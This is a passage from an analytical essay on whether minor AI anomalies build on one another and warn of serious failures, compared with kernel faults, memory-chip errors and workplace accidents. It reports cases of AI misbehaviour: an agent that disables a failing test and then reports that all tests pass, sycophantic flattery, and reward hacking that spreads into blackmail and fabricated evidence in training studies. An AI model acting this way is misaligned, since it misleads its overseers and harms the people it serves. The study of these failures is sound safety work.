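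Closing the chat removes an invented citation but not the flaw in the model that produced it, just as killing a process leaves the bug in the kernel. Other users may receive invented citations too, which is a reason to log the error even though it left no damage. If the chat is kept and the developer later trains a model on it, the invented article itself may also reach other users.

#### The same citation in an agent's memory

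Now suppose that an agent saves the invented article to its memory, and later sessions use that memory to write reports.

The error has reached shared state, which is what makes some oopses dangerous, but nothing has reported it. The closest match in Linux is the hidden damage that Coppik and colleagues found in runs that seemed to finish normally, rather than an oops or a warning.

Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a stored error can become "silently authoritative" when later sessions treat it as established knowledge, turning a temporary failure into a lasting one. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a similar failure in a personal-assistant agent. The system had saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model replied that it had received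 a follow-up task from the alert and gave the user made-up instructions to grant a background program access to the whole disk.

When the kernel kills a process after an oops, a lock the process held often stays locked and keeps other processes away from a corrupted record. Agent memory lacks this protection. *Ring-0 by Default* lists locks between agents as missing, along with any review of a note before an agent saves it, so the next session can immediately read a false citation in a saved note.

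#### A coding agent that disables a failing test

A coding agent changes a program, runs the project's tests and finds that one fails. It disables that test, continues working and reports that all the tests pass.

Here a coded check did detect an error. The failed test resembles a warning, since the agent can keep working and fix the problem. But switching the test off matches none of the Linux categories. When kernel code causes an oops, the fault handler takes over, and the failed code has no control over what happens next. The coding agent handles its own fault and can remove the check that revealed it.

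The damage is in shared state, because everyone who later works on the project inherits a weaker set of tests. The case is more serious than an ordinary warning because those tests are less likely to catch the next error. Steinder and Franke list concealment by the agent as one of five kinds of failure specific to agents.

Recognising the anomaly still takes some judgement. Programmers sometimes disable a test for good reasons, perhaps because the test is wrong, and the user may have asked the agent to disable it. A program could compare the tests that ran before and after the agent's work and log a warning if any had disappeared. A person could then decide whether the change was legitimate.

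#### A bad configuration that affects every user

Paul and Nandy describe a company system that answered questions by finding relevant documents and passing them to a language model. It chose documents whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, were similar to the question's. Then a scheduled job switched the documents to a new embedding model while the questions stayed on the old one. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41.

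The system still found documents, and the model still wrote fluent answers from them, but many of the documents were now irrelevant. This went on for nine days, until a user complained. A milder mistake of the same kind might make every answer slightly worse and go unnoticed for longer.

When a configuration change makes a system's answers slightly worse, no single session is at fault, so there is no session to kill. Linux panics when it cannot remove the failed part, and applying that rule here would shut down the whole service over a small drop in quality. Restoring the old configuration is the sensible response, but it matches neither an oops nor a panic.

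Oopses are also awkward to count, because an operator could record one bad change or the thousands of bad answers it causes. With a limit of 10,000, counting changes would never stop the system, while counting answers might stop a busy one within hours.

This anomaly is at least easy to detect automatically. In their test system, Paul and Nandy added a check that the average similarity score stayed above 0.62. A score of 0.41 would have failed that check on the first day, so the bad configuration would have produced a warning. Each system needs its own threshold, however.

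#### Flattery that users like

A chatbot tells users that their weak business plans are brilliant, and they give it high ratings.

In kernel terms, giving flattering answers is ordinary operation. Nothing fails, and the ratings that might have exposed a problem improve. Whether the flattery is an anomaly depends on the specification. It is one if the developer asked for honest feedback. But if the developer trained the model to earn high ratings and wrote nothing about honesty, the system is doing what it was built to do, and the mistake is in the goal.

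Flattery may also be impossible to identify in any one conversation, because some business plans are brilliant. The evidence would be a pattern across conversations, such as a chatbot praising good and bad plans equally. This makes flattery more like drift than an event that a system can log.

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that people who are repeatedly satisfied with a system can come to rely on it more than its quality justifies, and that they may discover this only when something important goes wrong. Their perspective piece does not measure how often this happens. But if they are right, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that flattery is harmless.

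### How typical these cases are

Paul and Nandy took 97 of their incidents from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Two researchers sorted them into 23 kinds of failure in five groups, according to where each failure began:

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common kind |
|---|---:|---|
| Finding documents | 38 | Outdated or mismatched document index |
| Generating text | 31 | Invented content based on poor documents |
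| Using tools | 29 | A slow tool that holds up the rest of the system |
| Coordinating steps | 28 | Endless retries or loops |
| Passing data between parts | 24 | Errors in converting data types |

The bad configuration is an example of the most common kind of incident, which accounts for 10.7% of the total. Invented content based on poor documents is second, at 8%. The citation cases are similar to this second kind, although a chatbot can also invent a source without reading any documents.

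The saved citation has less support as a typical case. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of bugs in agent software, puts 86 faults under reasoning and control, 38 of which concern an agent's lifecycle and state. But the state faults it describes include agents that fail to keep information between sessions, which is a different problem from keeping false information. Wu's alert is a better match, but it is one incident in one person's system.

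Paul and Nandy don't list disabled tests or flattery among the leading kinds of failure, but this doesn't show that either is rare. Users who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain, and a disabled test sends no alert, so such cases would often not meet the study's criteria for inclusion.

Many common failures are closer to an oops than any of the five cases. Slow tools account for 6.7% of the incidents, endless retries for 6%, and changes in the format that a tool expects for 5.3%. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) puts errors that occur while an agent is running a tool in a separate category from bad reasoning. Software can catch many of these failures without judging what an answer means. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, recommends limiting the number of steps to stop loops and counting the text sent to the model to prevent overload. For invented facts, it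 recommends fact-checking and comparison with sources, which are much harder to automate reliably.

The five cases therefore lean towards failures that trip no check, but such failures are common. Paul and Nandy found that 51% of the incidents they collected involved wrong output that passed every health check. Every incident in their collection had a documented cause, so it leaves out failures that went unnoticed or unexplained.

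## Whether minor AI anomalies build on one another

The saved citation and the disabled test matter mainly because they affect later work. According to Premise 2, some minor anomalies leave damage in shared state, and this damage matters most if it helps cause another error. In an AI system, a mistake can persist in the text a model is reading, the memory and files an agent saves, the infrastructure that runs the model, or the weights that the next round of training produces.

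### Mistakes in the text a model reads

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on its context, which is the text it can read during the current session. This includes the user's messages, tool results and the model's own earlier replies. If those replies are full of mistakes, the most plausible continuation may be another mistake.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

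The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. This could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured how often the model got turn 100 right. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make every later turn wrong.

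Both causes mattered. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as the researchers raised the share of wrong answers in the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length. But they too became less accurate as the errors increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

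Adding up numbers is very different from an agent's usual work, so the team also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because the team looked for agents that kept repeating their mistakes, and an agent can do that simply because it never knew the right answer.

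### How a rising error rate adds up

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and has a 1% chance of an error at each. On average it makes 1 error. Now suppose that each past error adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an error at every later step. (These numbers are invented, not estimates from any experiment.) If E_n is the expected number of errors after n steps, then

E_{n+1} = E_n + 0.01 + 0.02 × E_n

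Starting from zero errors, this gives

E_n = 0.5 × (1.02^n − 1)

After 100 steps, the agent has made about 3.1 errors on average.

The chance of finishing with no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%, whether the error rate stays constant or rises after the first error. The other 63% of runs contain 1.6 errors on average if the rate is constant and 4.9 if it rises. An evaluation that only records whether a run was flawless would miss this difference.

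The gap widens quickly in longer runs. Over 200 steps, the agent with a constant error rate makes 2 errors on average, while the one with a rising error rate makes more than 20.

Agents now work on much longer tasks than they did when Sinha's study came out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models can complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Hours of human work do not correspond directly to the number of steps an agent takes, but longer tasks give errors more time to build up.

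The example also leaves out recovery. A real agent can notice an error and fix it, which would slow the increase or stop it.

### Whether reasoning solves the problem

When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, which makes them write out their working before they answer, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong.

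The researchers suggest two explanations. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers, which may weaken the models' tendency to continue a text in the same way. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Earlier context is harder to ignore when the task is to improve on a failed attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Performance typically dropped by 10–20%. On one set of competition maths problems, reading a single wrong solution reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, from 52% to 18%.

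The strongest models' scores fell much less. Across four sets of maths problems, GPT-5 never lost more than about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than about 4. Each set contained only 10 to 21 problems, so differences this small are not very precise.

Labelling the wrong solution as wrong did not restore the other models' accuracy. To find out why, the researchers used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A program can compare the structures of any two solutions. The models' solutions were more similar to a failed attempt when the models had read it first. The models apparently reused part of its reasoning even when told not to copy it.

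More mistakes seem to make this worse. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice science questions, and all of them became more susceptible as earlier mistakes accumulated. Models also became more confident after seeing answers in their context, including wrong ones. The direction matches the rising rate in the worked example, but the size of the increase for a typical agent is unknown.

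Keeping a record of a mistake can also help. *AMBER* (2026) compares two ways for a web-browsing agent to keep notes. In one task, both agents tried a command called clear(), which the browser tool rejected. The agent that could only add to its notes kept the error on record and never tried the command again. The other agent overwrote its note, recording the field as now clear, and issued the command eight times. This single example doesn't show how often either outcome occurs.

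*When to Intervene?* (2026) looks at agents that recovered from one error without help and then made another. They recovered from 56.8% of the later errors. The rate was 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were not. Recovering from one error may therefore prepare an agent for the next, at least when the two are similar.

### Errors saved to memory and files

A mistake that exists only in an agent's context is a local error. Once the agent acts on it, the mistake may also exist in a file or database, where correcting the context does not fix it.

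Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, examined what happens when an agent's history doesn't match the current state of its work. Their agents had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or venue in each square. The researchers saved 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over with different versions of the history while the wrong value stayed in the grid.

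One version added a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value. The new model then got 66% of the next few squares right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. Another version rewrote the history so that the earlier agent appeared to have entered the correct value in the first place. This lowered the score to 44%, compared with 50% when the history was unchanged.

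Both versions contained the correct value, so its presence alone was not enough. One plausible explanation is that the rewritten history presented the square as finished, so the new model had no reason to revisit it. The researchers do not settle on an explanation because the two versions also differed in other ways, such as whether the value appeared in a user's message or in the agent's own action.

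A second experiment used simulated apps with a shared database. The new model completed 45% of tasks when a message correctly reported that a database change had failed, and 28% when the message falsely reported that the change had succeeded.

Pakhomov and colleagues created these situations deliberately, but similar ones also arose on their own. In the grid tasks, agents declared 1,074 runs finished. In 393 of these (37%), the grid held a wrong value whose entry the tool had reported as successful.

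Errors can also persist in an agent's long-term memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) follows false information through the memory of an agent that handles text and images. The researchers distorted individual facts as the agent stored them, then asked questions that depended on those facts. The share of wrong answers was 43 percentage points higher than with undistorted memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory.

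Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. This is the clearest evidence for premise 2, because the researchers changed one stored fact at a time and measured what followed. However, they tested only one model, Qwen3-VL-30B, on 20 scenes.

Stored notes can distort a model's later judgments even when they contain no false facts. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), models kept notes from harmless interactions with a user and later judged that user's work. Some of the notes concerned rigour, and 92% of these included an explicit rule for evaluating the work. The models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments when they had no notes, but with the notes about rigour the rate rose to 46% for Claude Opus 4.8, 54% for Claude Fable 5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet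 5.

These models are much newer than those in Sinha's study, so progress since 2025 has not removed the problem. The anomaly would also be hard to log, because a note that a user values rigour looks like good service, and the harm appears only when the agent applies the note too broadly in another session.

Deleting a bad note may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction:

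1. An agent draws a faulty rule from past tasks and stores it.
2. The rule leads it to take wrong steps in a new task.
3. The agent saves a record of those steps.
4. Somebody deletes the rule.
5. The agent later draws lessons from its saved records and arrives at the same faulty rule again.

When an agent repeatedly rewrites its memory to save space, a false claim in one version can pass into later versions (*KEEPER*, 2026).

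To break the cycle, Wang and colleagues built an agent that saves only records of what happened. It works out rules when a task needs them and discards them afterwards. It did better than an agent that stores rules in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. On ALFWorld with Llama 4 Scout, its success rate was 55%, compared with 43% for the agent that stores rules. This design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the records can still carry errors forward.

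The results don't show how much of the difference came from error reproduction. The team found that new faulty rules tended to be associated with earlier ones, but this is weaker evidence than an experiment that plants a rule and tracks its effects. Despite the paper's title, the agent with stored rules outperformed ReAct, a standard design with no memory between tasks, in all nine combinations. An operator who switched memory off to avoid lasting errors would usually get worse performance.

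### Errors that pass between agents and components

Several agents or programs often share one task, and each may treat the previous one's output as correct. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this in database work, where an early mistake in the data feeds into later queries and plans until the system is "increasingly confident yet increasingly wrong".

Paul and Nandy cite a 2026 experiment by Xie and colleagues in which a single planted error led to widespread failure among cooperating agents. In 34% of the incidents Paul and Nandy collected themselves, a failure in one part of the system grew as it passed through other parts. In 8 of 10 incidents involving a slow tool, the system's total throughput fell by 60–80% within minutes.

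Faults also spread in their laboratory tests. The researchers built a system with six components and introduced 23 kinds of fault, one at a time. Without safeguards against spreading, a fault reached 3.8 components on average.

The 34% figure shows that spreading is common in the failures people notice, but it does not measure how often minor anomalies spread. The collection included only faults that affected users or alerted an engineer. Faults that spread are more likely to do either, so faults that stayed small would mostly be missing.

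### Infrastructure faults that hide one another

The software and hardware that run a model can fail too. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how three faults made the company's Claude models less reliable in August and September 2025:

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a version that could read longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed its load made this much more common. The share peaked two days later at 16%, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) specifies was during the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.
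- **Corrupted text.** From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally made models put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or syntax errors into code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Lost words.** Another change in late August exposed a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and probably some requests to other models.

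None of these faults caused the others, but they produced different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints contradicted one another and pointed to no single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the increase with the change they had made that day. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault appeared, Anthropic announced in a public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

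Anthropic found that its evaluations missed the decline in Claude's performance partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Recovery is good for users, but it can make the effects of a fault too small to prompt an investigation.

The "sticky" routing comes closer to one anomaly leading to another. Once a message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too, because the first one left behind an assignment that affected where they went.

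In December 2024, engineers had noticed a problem similar to the lost words in one particular setting and added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a different operation. For eight months it had suppressed the symptoms of a small anomaly while leaving a fault that the next change to the code could expose.

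A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which one evaluation later linked to a 3% drop in performance. Each change reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic was involved.

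That bug's effects did build up within a session. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it did so on every turn from then on. The agent kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it become forgetful and repetitive.

Overall, these incidents give only limited support to premise 2. Most of the faults made one another harder to find, so each lasted longer, but they did not create new faults.

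### Misbehaviour learned in training

A mistake in one session can reach a model's weights only through later training. Developers train new versions on the output of earlier ones and reward models for succeeding at tasks. Either practice can teach a model to misbehave. The best-studied case is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A coding model might make the tests pass without solving the problem, much like the agent that disabled a failing test.

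Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether learning to cheat in this way leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. In the training runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end.

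The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming exercises. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In another, it could fabricate evidence against a human colleague so that the firm would give its AI trading programme a larger role. Misbehaviour on these and other tests rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

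How training presents the cheating makes a large difference. In some runs, Jose and Stastny told the model that passing the tests was its only goal and that cheating was acceptable. These models still cheated, but they scored about the same on the other tests as models that had never cheated. The team notes that Golechha and colleagues tried this on other models in 2026 and found no measurable benefit.

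A different precaution made misalignment worse. Before the programming exercises, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as useful and harmless. The model came to express this view and defended it when challenged. After it learned to cheat, though, its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without this training. A model's stated view of a small misbehaviour is therefore a poor guide to what the misbehaviour will lead to.

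The best evidence that a small fault in training data can grow comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026). Models trained to imitate example solutions could learn to cheat even if only 1% of the examples did. The cheating resurfaced when the models later went through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This second stage made the cheating stronger and extended it beyond the original kind of task.

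Other results are milder. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, though tests for deception revealed subtler signs. The outcome evidently depends on the model, the training method and the tests.

Later training will not necessarily remove such habits once a model has learned them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training a model to be more consistent can strengthen its existing misbehaviour. The paper examined minor reward hacking, among other habits.

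All these researchers set out to produce the behaviour they were studying. None of them shows that one disabled test in one customer's project leads to a dangerous model. For that to happen, the developer would have to train on the project without noticing the problem, or reward the same trick many times. Both are possible, and the result with 1% of examples suggests that training on unnoticed bad examples would not require many of them.

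### What a fresh session clears

Ending a session and starting another works reliably only against mistakes in the context, which the strongest reasoning models already handle fairly well.

Clearing even part of the context can help. Gemma 3 12B kept an accurate running total for longer when Sinha and colleagues limited its context to the most recent turns. But each turn in that task depends little on earlier ones. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning shows what can happen when a task does depend on earlier context. Clearing the context also "discards the diagnosis along with the hazard", according to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why agents built on small models repeat an action they have just seen fail.

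A fresh session does not clear saved memory, files or databases. The next agent inherits whatever is wrong with them and may not have the only text that explained it. The grid experiment suggests that the new session should get a short, truthful note about what is still wrong instead of a tidy history.

Starting a new session may remove the symptom of an infrastructure fault for one user. In 2025, a user stuck on the wrong server might have reached the right one by starting a new conversation. In 2026, a new Claude Code session would have kept its reasoning until it sat idle for an hour. The fault remained in both cases, and a user with a workaround had less reason to report it.

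A habit learned in training is present from the start of every session. Removing it takes further training or a switch to a different model, such as a version from before the habit appeared.

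## Whether minor anomalies are warning signs of serious failures

A model with a bad habit from training may misbehave slightly in many sessions, even if no session affects another. These small failures are still worth counting if the same habit could cause a serious one. Premise 3 covers this case because it applies whether past anomalies make a serious failure more likely or only show that one is likely.

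### Cause, common cause or no connection

Minor and serious failures can be related in three ways:

- One causes the other. An agent saves a false price to its memory, and a later session uses it to sign a bad contract.
- Both have the same cause. A model that misreads vague instructions puts a few files in the wrong folder, and months later it deletes the wrong database. The misplaced files contributed nothing to the deletion.
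- They are unrelated. A chatbot makes spelling mistakes, and an intruder gets into its customer records with a stolen password.

The right response to minor errors depends on how they are related to serious ones. If minor errors cause serious ones, cleaning up after each error lowers the risk. If both come from a flaw in the model, cleaning up does not lower the risk, but a count of minor errors helps the operator find the systems that need repair. If they are unrelated, a low count of minor errors gives the operator no reason to expect fewer serious ones.

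### Why a correlation cannot separate the first two

Suppose a company runs the same agent for many customers. Some deployments are more error-prone than others, perhaps because their tools are less reliable. Within each deployment, errors occur at random at a constant rate, and no error influences another.

Suppose the error rates vary across deployments according to a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 100 per task. (The numbers are invented.) This means that most deployments have a low error rate, a few have a high one, and the average is 1/100, or 1% per task. To update the estimate for one deployment, the operator adds the errors seen to the shape and the tasks completed to the rate. After n tasks and k errors, the expected error rate is

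(1 + k) / (100 + n)

After 100 tasks, a deployment with no errors has an expected error rate of 1/200, or 0.5%, and one with three errors has an expected error rate of 4/200, or 2%. Past errors therefore predict a fourfold difference in future errors, even though they do not cause them.

At a second hypothetical company, all deployments start out identical, with an error rate of 1%. Each error does lasting damage that raises the rate, while practice slightly lowers it. If these two effects together follow the formula above, the rate after 100 tasks is half a percentage point higher for each error made. Any given sequence of errors is then exactly as likely at the second company as at the first, so nobody could tell the two apart from their logs, however long the logs were.

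The formula also applies only to errors in general. If one error in a thousand is serious at both companies, a deployment with three errors also has four times the risk of a serious failure. If serious failures come from somewhere else, such as stolen passwords, the error count doesn't help predict them.

### Clearing the state

Finding out whether minor errors cause serious failures or only share a cause with them requires an intervention. The simplest test is to clear whatever the errors left behind and see whether the risk falls. For an agent, this means restoring its memory and files from a clean copy while keeping the same model, tools and type of work. At the second company, this would lower the risk for a deployment with three errors from 2% to 1%, the same as for a new deployment. At the first company, the risk would stay at 2%.

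Comparing a deployment with its own past can be misleading. Three errors in 100 tasks is a rate of 3%, but the expected future rate is only 2% even if nobody clears anything, because some deployments with three errors were just unlucky. An operator who cleared all the deployments with three errors would see their error rate fall by a third and might credit the clearing. The fair comparison is with similar deployments that the operator chose at random to leave alone.

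The test also needs a lot of data. If the operator clears 50 deployments and each completes another 100 tasks, the two explanations predict about 50 and 100 errors, a difference that is easy to detect. For a single deployment they predict about one error and two, which would be hard to tell apart. If only one error in a thousand is serious, even 5,000 tasks would probably produce no serious failures, so in practice the operator would have to run the test on minor errors.

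If clearing the state lowers the risk, something in that state was contributing to the risk, but it may not have been the errors. A user may have saved a mistaken instruction on the first day that caused both the risk and all three errors. To rule this out, researchers would have to add or remove individual errors, as Sinha and colleagues did when they controlled how many mistakes a model saw in its own history. Such experiments show that small errors can cause more small errors. Nobody seems to have used them to test whether small errors also cause serious failures in deployed AI systems.

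### Memory chips

The record for computer memory is much longer. A memory chip occasionally returns a bit that differs from the one it stored. Servers keep extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors of this kind. These are called correctable errors, and they are usually invisible to software. If too many bits are wrong at once, the error is uncorrectable, and the machine typically shuts down.

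*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) studied most of Google's servers over nearly two and a half years. Each year about a third of the machines had at least one correctable error, and 1.3% had an uncorrectable one. Depending on the type of machine, a memory module was 27 to more than 400 times as likely to have an uncorrectable error in a month when it had a correctable error as in a month when it had none. Between 65% and 80% of uncorrectable errors came after a correctable error in the same month.

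By these measures, correctable errors are an excellent warning sign, but the chance of an uncorrectable error after a correctable one was still only 0.1% to 2.3% per month. An operator who replaced every module at its first correctable error would therefore mostly throw away modules that would have worked normally for another month. Schroeder and colleagues thought such early replacement worthwhile only where downtime is very expensive.

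A correctable memory error can contribute to an uncorrectable one, or both can have the same cause. A stray particle can flip a bit without damaging the chip, and the bit stays wrong until something rewrites it. If a second bit nearby flips in the meantime, the two correctable errors combine into one that may be uncorrectable. A physical defect in the memory module can also produce both kinds of error.

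Some of Google's machines in effect ran the clearing test continuously, because they had a scrubber, hardware that reads through idle memory and corrects single-bit errors. Scrubbing removes random flips but cannot repair a defect. If random flips were building up into uncorrectable errors, the link between correctable and uncorrectable errors should have been weaker on machines with scrubbers. Yet the increase of more than 400 times occurred on a type of machine with a scrubber. A fifth of the affected modules also accounted for over 94% of all correctable errors, a concentration that would be expected from defects but not from random particles. The researchers concluded that most of the errors probably came from defects. The comparison between machines is rough, though, because those with scrubbers also had weaker error correction.

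Newer studies find that the warning is less dependable. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures*, examined logs from about 250,000 Huawei servers with three types of processor. They trained several programs to predict which modules would have an uncorrectable error in the next 30 days. These are the results for LightGBM, which did best overall:

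| Processor type | Failures with no earlier correctable error | Alarms that were right | Predictable failures caught | All failures caught (estimate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intel Purley | 27% | 54% | 80% | 58% |
| Intel Whitley | 58% | 46% | 54% | 23% |
| Huawei K920 | 18% | 51% | 57% | 47% |

The researchers excluded failures without an earlier correctable error from the test, so the last column combines two of the others. On Whitley machines, even a good program that monitors correctable errors would miss about three in four failures. Yu and colleagues suspect that differences in error correction explain much of the variation.

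The link is weaker still in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply data to AI processors. In *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 466 million correctable errors from nineteen data centres, along with 3,334 uncorrectable errors that needed immediate action. Raising an alarm whenever part of a chip had more than 500 or 1,000 correctable errors in a day worked poorly. Programs trained on the full history of correctable errors did no better. On average, 22% of their alarms were right, and they caught 15% of the failures.

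The researchers suggest that heavy use tends to cause correctable errors in this type of memory, while hardware faults, such as broken connections between the layers, tend to cause uncorrectable ones. Sudden bursts of correctable errors were more informative than the total number. Among servers that had ever had ten correctable errors within a minute, 26% also had a serious error, compared with 16% of the rest.

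Whether earlier errors warn of a failure also depends on how large an area of memory the operator monitors. Gu, Gu and colleagues, in *Cordial* (2025), studied more than 80,000 of these memory stacks in clusters that train large AI models. Of the 421 stacks that failed, 246 had given no earlier sign. Over 95% of failures in individual rows of memory cells came without an earlier error in the same row. But failures clustered in neighbouring rows, so Gu and colleagues got better predictions by monitoring the surrounding area.

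Operators of AI systems should expect similar variation. A type of minor error that predicts serious failures in one model may not predict them in the next, so operators have to measure the link again after each major change.

### Heinrich's ratio and its critics

The idea that small failures come before large ones is older than computers. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, a writer on industrial safety, analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents with no injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that preventing minor injuries would also prevent deaths. Nobody can check the ratio because his original data are not available.

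Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They estimated how much each additional incident at a mine multiplied the odds of a death there in the following year:

| Type of incident | On its own | After allowing for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---:|---:|
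| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable incident with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

On their own, all four types of incident predicted deaths. But people work more hours at a large mine, so it has more incidents of every kind, including deaths. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked, most of the link disappeared, and the figures for the two middle rows were no longer distinguishable from 1, which means no effect. Mine size is a common cause of incidents and deaths, so a simple count can make the incidents look like warnings. An AI company would have the same problem if it compared its busiest and quietest customers by total errors instead of errors per task.

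Incidents with no injury were still weakly linked to later deaths. About three quarters of these incidents were unplanned falls of the roof or rock face, which could easily have killed someone. Near misses predicted deaths slightly better than ordinary injuries did, perhaps because they came from deadlier hazards.

Yorio and Moore found a correlation between lesser incidents in mines and the risk of a death. They conclude that mines can reduce that risk by reducing lesser incidents, but the correlation alone doesn't show this. If a dangerous roof causes both, supporting the roof would reduce the risk of a death, but treating minor injuries more carefully would not.

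In *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, Salminen, Saari and colleagues (1992) investigated 99 serious accidents in Finland, 20 of them fatal, and found that the fatal accidents differed from the others in type and in contributing factors. All 99 were serious, however, so the study did not compare serious accidents with minor ones.

*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same*, a 2024 study of North American construction work, compares serious injuries and deaths with minor injuries. Safety experts read descriptions of 38 incidents without knowing how badly anyone had been hurt, and judged whether each of seven factors was present. Two factors separated the serious cases from the minor ones. A safeguard that works even when someone makes a mistake, such as a physical barrier, was missing in all 13 serious cases and 1 of the 13 minor ones. The workers lacked an adequate plan or did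 not follow one in 12 of the serious cases and 3 of the minor ones.

The seven factors were about equally common in the serious cases and in 12 near misses that could have killed someone, which the researchers took as strong evidence that companies can learn from such near misses. But the rates of missing safeguards match partly because the researchers counted an incident as a dangerous near miss only if a safeguard was missing. With so few cases, they could also have failed to detect real differences in the other factors.

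A 2015 study by Bellamy, reviewed in the construction paper, helps reconcile the two sides. It found that, among accidents involving the same type of hazard, every cause of a fatal accident also appeared in non-fatal ones, though in different proportions. Small accidents seem to be informative about large ones involving the same hazard, and much less informative about others. For an AI agent, a blocked attempt to delete a customer database is therefore a better warning of a disastrous deletion than even many invented film titles.

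Some safety researchers have moved from counting injuries to checking safeguards. In *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (2026), Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues studied 31 utility and construction organisations and measured the share of high-energy hazards, such as suspended loads, that had a working safeguard. Organisations with a higher share had fewer serious injuries and deaths over the long term. This too is a correlation, but it is easier to see how a missing safeguard could lead to a death than how a minor injury could.

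### How NASA got used to a warning

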